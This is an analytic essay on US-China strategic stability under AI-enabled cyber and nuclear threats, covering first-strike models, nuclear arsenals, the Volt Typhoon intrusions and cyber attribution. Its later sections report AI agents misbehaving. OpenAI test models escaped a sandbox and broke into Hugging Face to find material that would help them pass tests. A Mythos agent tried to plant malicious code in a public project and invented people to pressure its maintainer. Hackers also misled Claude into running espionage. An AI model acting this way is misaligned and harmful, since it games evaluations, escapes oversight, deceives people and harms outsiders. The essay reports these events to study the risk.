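# Strategic stability between the United States and China under AI-enabled cyber and nuclear threats

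## What strategic stability means between the United States and China

Strategic stability is the condition in which neither of two nuclear-armed states has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to race to build more of them. American strategists developed the idea during the Cold War with the Soviet Union in mind. They now apply it to China, whose arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. AI systems can now break into computer networks and search satellite images, and they may eventually advise commanders in a crisis. The worry is that one of these abilities could give Washington or Beijing a new reason to use nuclear weapons first.

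Li Bin, a nuclear security specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, divides strategic stability into two parts in an essay in Kim's *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2021). Crisis stability exists when neither state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Arms-race stability exists when neither has an incentive to start or join an arms race. Improving one can weaken the other. A state that fears for its small arsenal may build several hundred extra missiles so that some will survive an attack, which could make it calmer in a crisis but also set off an arms race.

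Such a state wants a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. This depends only partly on how many weapons it has. Some weapons have to survive, and so does somebody with the authority to order their use. The order has to reach the crews, and the missiles have to get past the attacker's defences. Much of this depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, communications and procedures by which leaders detect an attack and order or, just as importantly, forbid the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States only the president can give the order, while in China the authority lies with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs.

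Escalation is any increase in the violence or scope of a conflict, and strategists classify it by intent. In deliberate escalation, leaders choose to intensify the fighting to win or to avoid losing. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts intentionally but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. For example, American aircraft might bomb a Chinese command post to stop conventional missile launches. If the post also passes orders to nuclear units, Beijing may conclude that a strike on its nuclear forces has begun. Accidental escalation results from an event that nobody in charge chose, such as a warning system malfunctioning or a crew firing without orders.

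### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two governments that both want to avoid nuclear war can still start one because each fears that the other will attack first. The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of this problem in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may only want to leave. But the householder might think the burglar is about to shoot, and the burglar might think that the householder thinks so. Each further round of this reasoning gives them slightly more reason to shoot first.

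Schelling's own mathematics is more elaborate than it needs to be here; a stripped-down version will do. A government in a crisis can strike now or wait. If it strikes first, it destroys part of the enemy's force and suffers retaliation from what is left, a loss of L1. If it waits and the enemy strikes first, it suffers a bigger loss, L2. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. It puts the probability of an enemy attack at p. Waiting then has an expected loss of p × L2, and striking has a loss of L1, so the government prefers to strike when

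p > L1 / L2

The ratio on the right is the first-strike threshold, the perceived probability of an enemy attack above which striking first has a lower expected loss than waiting. If striking first means a loss of 60 and being struck first means a loss of 100, the threshold is 0.6. A government that puts the chance of attack at 50 per cent expects to lose 50 by waiting, less than the certain loss of 60 from striking, so it waits. At 70 per cent, it expects to lose 70 by waiting, so it strikes. Even a government that is not aggressive could do this, because it would accept a catastrophic loss of 60 to avoid an expected loss that is worse.

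If both sides have forces that can survive an attack and retaliate at nearly full strength, striking first barely reduces a side's losses. L1 might then be 95 and L2 100, which raises the threshold to 0.95. This is why Cold War strategists gave the odd-sounding advice that each side should want the other's missiles to be safe.

A new technology can upset this arrangement in three ways.

- It can lower L1. If software became good enough at picking mobile missile launchers out of satellite and radar images, an American first strike would leave fewer Chinese missiles to come back. Cut L1 from 60 to 30 and the threshold falls to 0.3.
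- It can raise L2. Suppose a government discovers that a well-timed intrusion could cut it off from its own forces, so that an enemy who moved first could go on striking without an answer. Raise L2 from 100 to 150, with L1 still at 60, and the threshold falls to 0.4.
- It can raise p. Malware in an early-warning network, or a false alarm in the middle of a crisis, leaves the threshold at 0.6 but might push a government's estimate of the danger from 0.5 to 0.65.

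One invention can have several of these effects at once, and on both sides. Launcher-finding software that lowers L1 for the United States also raises L2 for China, which now stands to lose more of its force by waiting. Suppose both sides have a threshold of 0.6 and estimate the chance of attack at 0.5, so both wait. The software then cuts the American L1 to 45, which lowers the American threshold to 0.45. Because that is below 0.5, striking now looks better than waiting. Chinese planners who can follow this reasoning will raise their own estimate of an attack, perhaps to 0.8, which is well above China's threshold of 0.6 even without the rise in its L2. American planners can anticipate this and may raise their own estimate in turn.

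The model can help show which way a given change pushes, but it can't be used to forecast because no one can measure these quantities. It also leaves out a lot, including leaders' options to disperse their forces, call the other side or back down. Li argues that a taboo on nuclear use has held states back even when they may have calculated that nobody would retaliate. In the model, a strong taboo would add to L1.

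The most important assumption to relax is that a government loses nothing by waiting if no nuclear attack comes. A government that is losing a conventional war will lose something anyway. If that loss is C, the threshold becomes (L1 − C) / (L2 − C). With losses of 60 and 100 as before and a C of 30, the threshold drops from 0.6 to about 0.43. It drops without any change in weapons because the government has less left to protect by holding back.

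### American and Chinese uses of the term

Americans are often said to use "strategic stability" narrowly, about nuclear weapons, and the Chinese to use it broadly, about relations between states in general. This is partly true. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese technical expert, describes two schools. The holistic school, which the author associates with Men Honghua of Tongji University, treats nuclear weapons as one factor among many in a comprehensive stability among nations. Its wide influence among academics and diplomats may be why nuclear dialogues with Chinese participants often include rather general agenda items. The other school, made up largely of technical experts and military scholars, uses the same two-part definition as Li.

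Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official who wrote the American companion to Li's essay in the Kim volume, thinks people exaggerate the difference. He argues that specialists on both sides share the concepts of crisis and arms-race stability, and that Americans also worry about the wider risks of war but don't include those worries in "strategic stability".

China has a more practical reason than vocabulary for its reluctance to adopt the Cold War framework. Washington and Moscow built that framework around two arsenals of similar size and relied on data exchanges, inspections and counting. China had a very small arsenal and protected it partly by hiding its size. An attacker who does not know how many missiles exist cannot be confident of destroying them all, which the Brookings author calls "quantitative ambiguity". Publishing the numbers, the most basic step in Cold War arms control, would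 have removed some of that protection. The same author concedes that secrecy alone stopped being enough as American detection improved, and that China turned to mobile missiles and submarines instead. The old argument for secrecy is therefore weaker than it was, but the habit has lasted, and Roberts observes that Western requests for transparency sound in China like requests to "become more like us".

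The American reluctance concerns mutual vulnerability, in which each side could do terrible damage to the other even after suffering a first strike. Washington came to tolerate this vulnerability in its relations with Moscow but has never settled whether to acknowledge it with Beijing. According to the Brookings essay, one American camp regards China's ability to retaliate as "a fact of life". The other holds that the United States cannot accept such exposure and should pursue damage limitation, which means finding and destroying Chinese weapons before launch and intercepting any that are launched.

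Li reports another American objection to publicly admitting vulnerability, the stability-instability paradox. If Beijing felt sure that nuclear war was ruled out, it might feel freer to use conventional force against a neighbour such as Japan. An American admission may not make much difference to Beijing's thinking, since Chinese planners know what their missiles can reach whether or not Washington acknowledges it. But it could lead Tokyo to doubt American promises of protection.

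The argument over words reflects a disagreement about how large the American L1 is. Chinese writers see missile defence and the tracking of mobile launchers and submarines as an effort to shrink it. Roberts gives the American reply that China already has an assured ability to retaliate, which neither limited missile defences nor conventional precision strike will change. If this is right, L1 is still very high and China has been building up its forces against a danger that does not exist, but if the Chinese writers are right, the buildup is a reasonable precaution. Much of the evidence that could settle the question is secret, and each government has cause to assume the worst. As a result, in Roberts's account, Beijing thinks American actions undermined stability and Chinese reactions preserved it, while Washington thinks the relationship was stable until China began to change its forces.

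### Forces, treaties and pledges in 2026

The United States has about six times as many usable warheads as China. The figures below are estimates for January 2026 from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute yearbook.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces | 1,770 | 34 |
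| In storage | 1,930 | 586 |
| **Military stockpile** | **3,700** | **620** |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | none |
| **Total inventory** | **5,042** | **620** |

The figures in the American column are more reliable. Washington declassified the size of its stockpile, which was 3,748 warheads as of September 2023 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025), and the current figure subtracts later retirements. China has never published a number, so Kristensen, Korda and colleagues work mainly from satellite images, official statements and conversations with officials in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). They can reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to China's new missile silos, and commercial images have not shown missiles going into those silos on any large scale. The figure of 34 deployed warheads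 is even less certain because it rests partly on what American officials have said in private.

China's nuclear arsenal is clearly growing. China had about 290 warheads in 2019, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), and since 2020 it has built some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has more launchers for these missiles than either the United States or Russia, though many may be empty. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but American forecasts of China's arsenal have a poor record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. The Pentagon has also stopped repeating its projection of 1,500 by 2035, which would still be less than half the current American stockpile.

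China's reasons for expanding its nuclear arsenal matter for arms-race stability because they affect where the expansion might stop. Some American officials see a drive for parity. Zhang, working from Chinese-language sources, argues that Beijing has always sized its force against whichever country it regards as its main adversary. Its force in the 1980s could hit Soviet cities and was nearly irrelevant to the United States. When Washington became the main adversary, after 2011, Chinese leaders judged that too little of their force would survive an American attack. If Zhang is right, the eventual size of the arsenal depends heavily on what the United States builds. Tong Zhao, another specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, gives a more political explanation. As Semafor summarised it in May 2026, Beijing came to believe that appearing weak was inviting American assertiveness, and it wants to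 undermine America's confidence in its own dominance. This motive is less reassuring because planners can estimate roughly how many missiles would survive an attack, but not how many it would take to shake another government's confidence.

No treaty limits the American or Chinese nuclear arsenal. New START, the 2010 agreement that capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, expired in February 2026. Shortly before it expired, Knox (2026) noted in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that the United States and Russia had been under such limits since 1972, and estimated that they could field hundreds of additional weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The United States would do this mostly by taking warheads out of storage. China was never a party to New START, but its planners have to account for that reserve.

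Nothing has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington had preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. China has resisted a three-way treaty, partly because its arsenal is smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). In November 2026 the presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Blinova (2026) in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the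 Russian state outlet Sputnik. That statement, which Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on in 1985, does not limit any country's forces.

China regards its no-first-use policy as its main contribution to stability. The government promises never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". It also promises unconditionally not to use or threaten to use them against states that have none or against nuclear-weapon-free zones. It says it keeps its forces at the minimum level that national security requires, but Kristensen and colleagues point out that it has never defined that minimum. Beijing restated the no-first-use policy in a white paper in November 2025. The United States does not rule out using nuclear weapons first, chiefly because allies such as Japan and South Korea rely on the possibility that it would use them in their defense.

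A pledge of this kind is only words, and specialists disagree about what it covers, but China's peacetime practice gives it some support. Most Chinese warheads are stored apart from their missiles, which leaves the force poorly placed for a surprise attack. China said in an April 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that, under a nuclear threat, the Central Military Commission would raise the alert level and prepare for a counterstrike to deter the enemy from attacking. But crews joining warheads to missiles for a counterstrike do much the same things as crews preparing to strike first, so a step that Beijing means as a deterrent could raise p, the American estimate of the chance that China will strike first.

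Kristensen and colleagues think a nuclear attack on China is unlikely to come without a preceding crisis and would more probably follow a period of rising tension, perhaps with conventional fighting already under way. Such a crisis is most likely over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its territory and that the United States arms without saying whether it would fight for it. They judge the stakes there to be high enough that both governments appear to keep open the option of using nuclear weapons, even first. The Pentagon assesses that Beijing would probably consider first use if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. In the model, such a defeat is a very large C, the cost that a government expects to bear even if no nuclear attack comes.

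A war over Taiwan would also put nuclear and conventional weapons in the same places. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead and can reach the American base on Guam. American commanders would have strong conventional reasons to destroy DF-26 launchers early, but they might be unable to tell which launchers had a nuclear mission.

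## AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure

A power company that finds a Chinese hacker in its network may be unable to tell whether the hacker is there to read files or to turn off the electricity, much as American commanders might be unable to tell a nuclear DF-26 missile from a conventional one. Espionage means copying information, while pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to an adversary's networks in peacetime to disrupt them later. Disruption is the attack itself, as in December 2015, when Russian hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and left about 225,000 customers without power for several hours.

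Cyber espionage and sabotage start in much the same way. The intruder gets in, steals passwords, works out how the network is laid out and leaves a way to return, whether the aim is to find documents or the controls for equipment. Software written to damage equipment would give a saboteur away, but the saboteur need not install it until the day of the attack. The victim therefore has to guess the intruder's intentions, mostly from the choice of target. An intrusion at a small-town water utility looks more like preparation for sabotage than one at a defence contractor, because the utility has far fewer secrets that a spy would want. An intelligence service might still want to know which utilities supply a military base.

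### Volt Typhoon and Silent Train

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state hacking group that broke into infrastructure on Guam and the American mainland. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign from mid-2021. Microsoft exposed it in May 2023 and concluded with medium confidence that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. By February 2024, American agencies were more confident about the group's purpose. They also said it had kept access to some networks for at least five years, which would put the earliest break-ins before 2021.

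One of the victims was the electricity and water utility in the small town of Littleton, Massachusetts. The industrial security company Dragos reported in 2025 that the group had spent more than 300 days in the utility's network and taken data on its operating procedures and the layout of its grid, but had not damaged anything. Taking the data was espionage, but such data mainly helps someone who wants to interfere with a grid.

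Around the turn of 2024, the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted the KV-botnet, a collection of hijacked home and office routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide its traffic. The group already had a replacement, which researchers at the telecoms company Lumen first saw in November 2023. *Silent Train* (Black Lotus Labs, 2026) describes how the hackers take over a series of routers and other internet-connected devices, some of them in the United States, and pass through them to reach a single target. Afterwards they erase their traces and discard the whole chain, so the authorities have no fixed network to take down. In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026), Lumen's lead researcher, Michael Horka, says that the group could assemble a new chain in under two minutes and that its sessions averaged about four hours.

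Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, including telecoms and satellite companies, defence contractors, government bodies, universities with military ties, and organisations in water, energy, rail, shipping, aviation and emergency services. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Energy Department facilities were also affected. Horka warned that the findings were incomplete. The group also used at least four, and probably five, zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. It found these flaws in products that manage many machines from one place, so a single break-in could give access to an entire company and sometimes its customers.

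The evidence for a link to Taiwan is circumstantial but fairly strong. The hackers repeatedly targeted Hawaii, California and Texas, which all have bases, communications and supply networks that American forces would need in a Pacific war. The same places would also interest a spy. Horka told Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, that the hackers had taken documents about military operations as well as passwords that could give them long-term access, and that the purpose was probably "a combination of the two".

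Beijing denies that Volt Typhoon is Chinese. In three reports in 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued that American intelligence agencies had made up the story to get money from Congress, and it linked the evidence to a criminal ransomware gang. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Wang Lei, a cyber official at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. His remarks were indirect, but Americans at the meeting took them as an admission and a warning. If they understood Wang correctly, Beijing was already using the access to pressure Washington in peacetime.

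Much less is public about American access to Chinese infrastructure. A 2012 presidential directive, which Edward Snowden leaked the following year, told officials to draw up a list of foreign targets for possible cyberattacks. Other Snowden documents showed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The agency wanted to spy on users of Huawei's equipment and to be able to launch attacks through it if the president ordered them. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had put malware into Russia's power grid. Nothing as specific has emerged about China's grid, but Chinese planners cannot safely assume that the United States has not penetrated it.

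China has also accused the United States of hacking its infrastructure. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the NSA and accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games and infrastructure in the surrounding province. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long intrusion into the National Time Service Center, which supplies the standard time that Chinese communications, banks and power grids rely on. The United States has not confirmed either accusation. If the second accusation is accurate, Chinese investigators had to ask, as American investigators did in Littleton, whether the intruders meant to spy or to prepare sabotage, because anyone who can read the time centre's files may also be able to change the time.

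### What AI has added

In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic caught hackers using its Claude model to run most of an espionage campaign. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not set out its evidence. The hackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

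Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It looked for weak points, wrote the code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. The hackers approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to a break-in. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its claims. Anthropic reported no sabotage, but it found signs that the group had passed lasting access on to other teams.

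Models have become much better at hacking since then. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat the institute's hardest range in every completed run. The table lists this result with earlier ones, including those in the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

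| Range | What it simulates | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | As above | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Later version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Company network with stronger security | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
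| Zero Energy | As above | GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is a much better test than the older ranges because its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that specialists had also reviewed the network's security. GPT-6.2 Astra found its own route every time. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Some conditions favoured the model. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make it refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave it a head start.

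Zero Energy also represents a company's computers, not the machinery that runs a power station or waterworks. The closest evidence on machinery comes from Cooling Tower, which an older model solved in three of ten attempts. Real products are harder still. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests against real software and hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

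AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish, in terms of the time they take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length, at 80 per cent reliability, had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models have exceeded that trend.

Attackers began to use such tools widely in the autumn of 2026. At the start of November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had evidence of a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but not yet of a matching rise in attacks that used them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and said attackers were combining security-testing software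 with cheap AI models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of these tools.

The NCSC found the attacks fairly unremarkable. They exploited familiar weaknesses, were noisy enough to detect easily, and would nearly all have failed against an organisation that followed standard security advice. This is reassuring for well-run networks, but many small utilities are not well run, and Volt Typhoon got into hundreds of organisations that people depend on. The agency also cautioned that future tools might be quieter.

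### How AI attacks could change a crisis

A crisis may last only days or weeks, so a faster attacker has more options. Volt Typhoon's long stay in Littleton suggests how patient a human group has to be to have access ready in advance. A government whose AI systems can get into a new network in hours may be able to wait until a crisis begins before looking for targets. The other side would then see a sudden burst of intrusions during the crisis and have little time to work out what they were for. How far this applies to industrial machinery is less clear, since an attacker has to understand a particular plant to disrupt it reliably.

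AI also lets a small team attack many more targets at once. In the slower of Anthropic's two examples, human approval took at most 20 minutes. If each target needs that long, one supervisor can handle 24 targets in an eight-hour shift. Most of those break-ins might fail, as they did in 2025, but dozens of simultaneous intrusions look like the start of a war even if the attacker only wants information. They also increase the chance of accidentally hitting a civilian network that carries military traffic, or even a network that serves nuclear forces.

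When a serious attempt costs $50, criminals and amateurs can afford to make thousands, and they won't stop during a crisis between the United States and China. Some will succeed against power or water companies. In the model of the first-strike threshold, these intrusions could raise p, each government's estimate of the chance of attack, even though neither government carried them out. Telling such an intrusion from a state operation takes time that leaders may think they don't have.

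AI used for cyber defense creates a different danger. It could find access that an adversary has kept hidden for years, and a government that expects to lose its access soon has a reason to use it now. In peacetime, stronger defenses are beneficial. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and the project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

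A small calculation shows when this pressure becomes serious. Suppose the defenders have a fixed chance of finding a foothold each day. If it is 0.1 per cent, the foothold has a 97 per cent chance of lasting through a 30-day crisis. If AI raises the daily chance to 5 per cent, the foothold has only a 21 per cent chance. Call this chance of survival s. The attacker puts the probability of war at w, gains V from the cyberattack if war comes, and pays a cost K for attacking if war would not otherwise have come. Attacking now is worth wV − (1 − w)K on average. Waiting is worth wsV, because the attacker gains only if war comes and the access is still there. Attacking now is therefore better when

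w(1 − s)V > (1 − w)K

Let V be 50 and K be 100, since starting an unnecessary war is worse than losing an advantage. With s at 97 per cent, the attacker should wait unless war is more than 98 per cent likely. With s at 21 per cent, that threshold drops to about 72 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. Fragile access gives a government little reason to attack when war seems unlikely, but it matters late in a crisis, when leaders already think war is probably coming and are looking for reasons to hold back.

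An attacker is under less pressure to strike early if it can regain lost access. Suppose its own AI can do so four times out of five. The chance of having access when it is needed then rises from 21 to 84 per cent, and attacking now makes sense only if war is more than about 93 per cent likely. Volt Typhoon has shown that it can return quickly. Losing a chain of routers sets it back only two minutes, although a patched zero-day is harder to replace. The danger therefore depends on whether defenders shut intruders out faster than the intruders can return. *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026) argues that attackers are ahead for now, because AI tools find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. If that is right, attackers would be under more pressure to strike early if defenders caught up, even though stronger defences are good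 in almost every other way.

A government that uses AI to search its power grid for intrusions during a crisis may find some that are years old and wrongly conclude that the adversary has just made them. Searching before a crisis avoids this mistake and removes the adversary's access at a time when the adversary has little reason to use it.

### The view that cyberattacks rarely escalate

Governments have attacked each other's computers for decades, and so far none of these attacks has started a war. *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, 2023) attributes this to the limits and secrecy of cyber operations. A government that suffers a cyberattack often can't retaliate in kind because it lacks access to a suitable target, and gaining access could take months. Even with access, the effects of a counterattack are uncertain and usually limited. Leaders seldom see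 a reason to answer limited harm with conventional military force, and because many operations are secret, they can do nothing without looking weak.

The Lonergans also argue that cyber operations can sometimes help calm a crisis. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an air strike, and the United States attacked Iranian military computers instead. The cyberattack gave the president a way to respond without killing anyone, and the confrontation did not grow into a war.

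Cyberattacks also work poorly as coercion. A threat has to be specific enough to believe, but a government that describes its access in detail shows the other side what to repair. If Wang meant to warn the Americans at the Geneva meeting, the warning was so vague that they had to interpret it, and it gave them another reason to hunt for the intruders. Ferren and colleagues find that American attempts to deter China's hacking have not changed its behaviour either.

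AI weakens the part of this argument that depends on access being slow and difficult. A government that can break into new targets within days will more often be able to retaliate when it wants to, and so will its opponent. A crisis that once allowed time for only one round of attack and counterattack could include several. Leaders may still not want to retaliate, because their governments' earlier reasons for restraint remain. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but not to change their basic goals.

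AI's effect on the amount of damage is harder to judge. The Ukrainian operators in 2015 restored power within hours, largely by sending crews to close the breakers by hand. If a single utility were attacked in the United States, where companies lend each other crews after storms, it would probably recover about as quickly. If 50 utilities lost power at once, fewer crews would be available to lend, and each utility would take longer to recover. Nobody has carried out an attack on that scale, so the claim that effects are limited is based on attacks that were mostly small.

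The argument about coercion is stronger. If AI helps defenders find hidden access, an attacker that makes even a vague threat risks losing the access it needs to carry out the threat. The exception is an attacker with so many ways in that it can give one up and still attack again. It could black out a single town and keep its other access in reserve, which would make its threat more believable than a diplomatic warning.

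A more basic difficulty is that the record comes mostly from peacetime and from crises in which both governments wanted to avoid a war. If China attacked American infrastructure during a war over Taiwan, the United States would already be fighting, and Beijing would be trying to slow American forces, with much less reason to limit the damage. In the model, large blackouts would raise C, the loss a government expects even if no nuclear attack comes, and a higher C lowers the first-strike threshold. The effect might be slight for a country as large as the United States. The Lonergans' evidence can't show how large the effect would be, because no nuclear power has ever shut down another's power grid during a war between them.

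## Attribution: who attacked, and who ordered it

Attribution means working out which machines sent the commands in a cyberattack, who was operating them, which government, if any, the operators worked for, and whether that government's leaders ordered the attack. American leaders will want all four answers if the power fails in Honolulu during a crisis over Taiwan.

An investigator can correctly answer one question about attribution and still be unable to answer the next. The commands might come from a server in Shanghai that someone in another country has hijacked. Or the investigator might identify the operators as Chinese army officers but find no evidence of whether anyone in Beijing ordered them to cut the power.

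Uncertainty about who ordered an attack predates computers. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) discusses the 1914 assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. The police caught Gavrilo Princip at the scene, but Austria-Hungary still had to decide whether he was an agent of the Serbian state. The head of Serbian military intelligence had helped arm the plotters, apparently without orders from the prime minister. Austria-Hungary held Serbia responsible anyway, and the First World War followed.

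Who ordered the blackout would matter a great deal to a president deciding what to do next. If Beijing ordered it, more attacks are probably coming. If a Chinese unit acted on its own, Beijing may be as alarmed as Washington and willing to help stop it. The distinction might matter little legally, because international law generally holds a state responsible for what its officials do even when they exceed their orders.

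### From the machine to the government

Rid and Buchanan divide an investigation into three levels. At the technical level, investigators establish how the intruder got in. At the operational level, they work out the design of the whole attack and profile the attacker. At the strategic level, they try to determine who was responsible and why. Their conclusions tend to become less certain from one level to the next, because a break-in leaves traces on a computer but the motive for it usually doesn't.

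The easiest part of attribution is identifying the machines used in an attack. Every connection has an address, and hackers often reuse the same servers to save money, which lets investigators link one break-in to another. Investigators may also be able to trace a rented server to payment records. Volt Typhoon leaves much less of this evidence because it sends its traffic through other people's routers, and its newer network keeps changing which routers it uses.

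To identify the operators, investigators look at their code, language and habits. When the United States indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014, part of the evidence was that the officers had set their systems to check for instructions during business hours in Shanghai, with breaks for lunch, nights and weekends. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language are both easy to fake. Rare code is better evidence. Researchers were reasonably sure that the same people had written Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared parts that few others could have obtained.

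A hacker's carelessness can reveal which government is behind an operation. In 2014 the security company CrowdStrike investigated a hacker who used the name "cpyy". Registration records connected the name to a man called Chen Ping, who had put his photographs online. Those in a folder labelled "office" showed military hats and a Shanghai building that turned out to be the headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

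Otherwise, the evidence linking attackers to whoever gave the order usually comes from intelligence agencies. In 1998 American officials discovered a large theft of data from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, a case they called Moonlight Maze. The FBI was overwhelmed at first. The Pentagon then added intercepted communications, human sources and old satellite images, which analysts searched for new communications equipment on suspect buildings. This evidence, most of which a private company could not have gathered, allowed investigators to blame the Russian government with reasonable confidence.

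When investigators lack evidence of who ordered an attack, prejudice can lead them to assume an answer. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and then assume, on thin evidence, that Iran directed them. An American investigator who has correctly identified a Chinese hacker could assume, on equally thin evidence, that the Central Military Commission ordered the attack.

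### What AI agents change

An AI agent, a program in which a model works through a long task by itself, removes some of the clues that investigators use to identify an attacker. It doesn't keep working hours that hint at a time zone, or post personal photographs that reveal where it works. It can write in any major language, and it can produce new code for each target where a human team would reuse old tools.

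In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had spent a weekend in its networks, carrying out thousands of actions from a shifting set of short-lived machines. The company could reconstruct what the agents had done but did not know which model they ran on. It might have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer having a record of it.

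Even identifying the intruders' model might not have helped much. Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, because commercial models refused to analyse the data. If the intruders had also left traces of GLM-5.2, that would have been very weak evidence of a Chinese attack, since the victim was using the same model. Investigators can learn more when attackers use a commercial model that runs on its developer's servers. Anthropic could study the 2025 espionage campaign in detail because the hackers had given their instructions to Claude.

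The intruders at Hugging Face were OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in an environment it believed was closed, but they got out and searched for material that would help them pass the tests. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the break-in, and for about a week nobody there knew about it. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

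Later that month, agents that AISI was testing also attacked outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute had given several models an exercise on its cyber ranges, with safeguards off and internet access on. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

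AISI found no resulting harm. It also cautions that the events were few and happened under unusual conditions, and that it can't be sure when the agent understood that its targets were real. Anthropic investigated other incidents involving Claude and found a similar problem. The model tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

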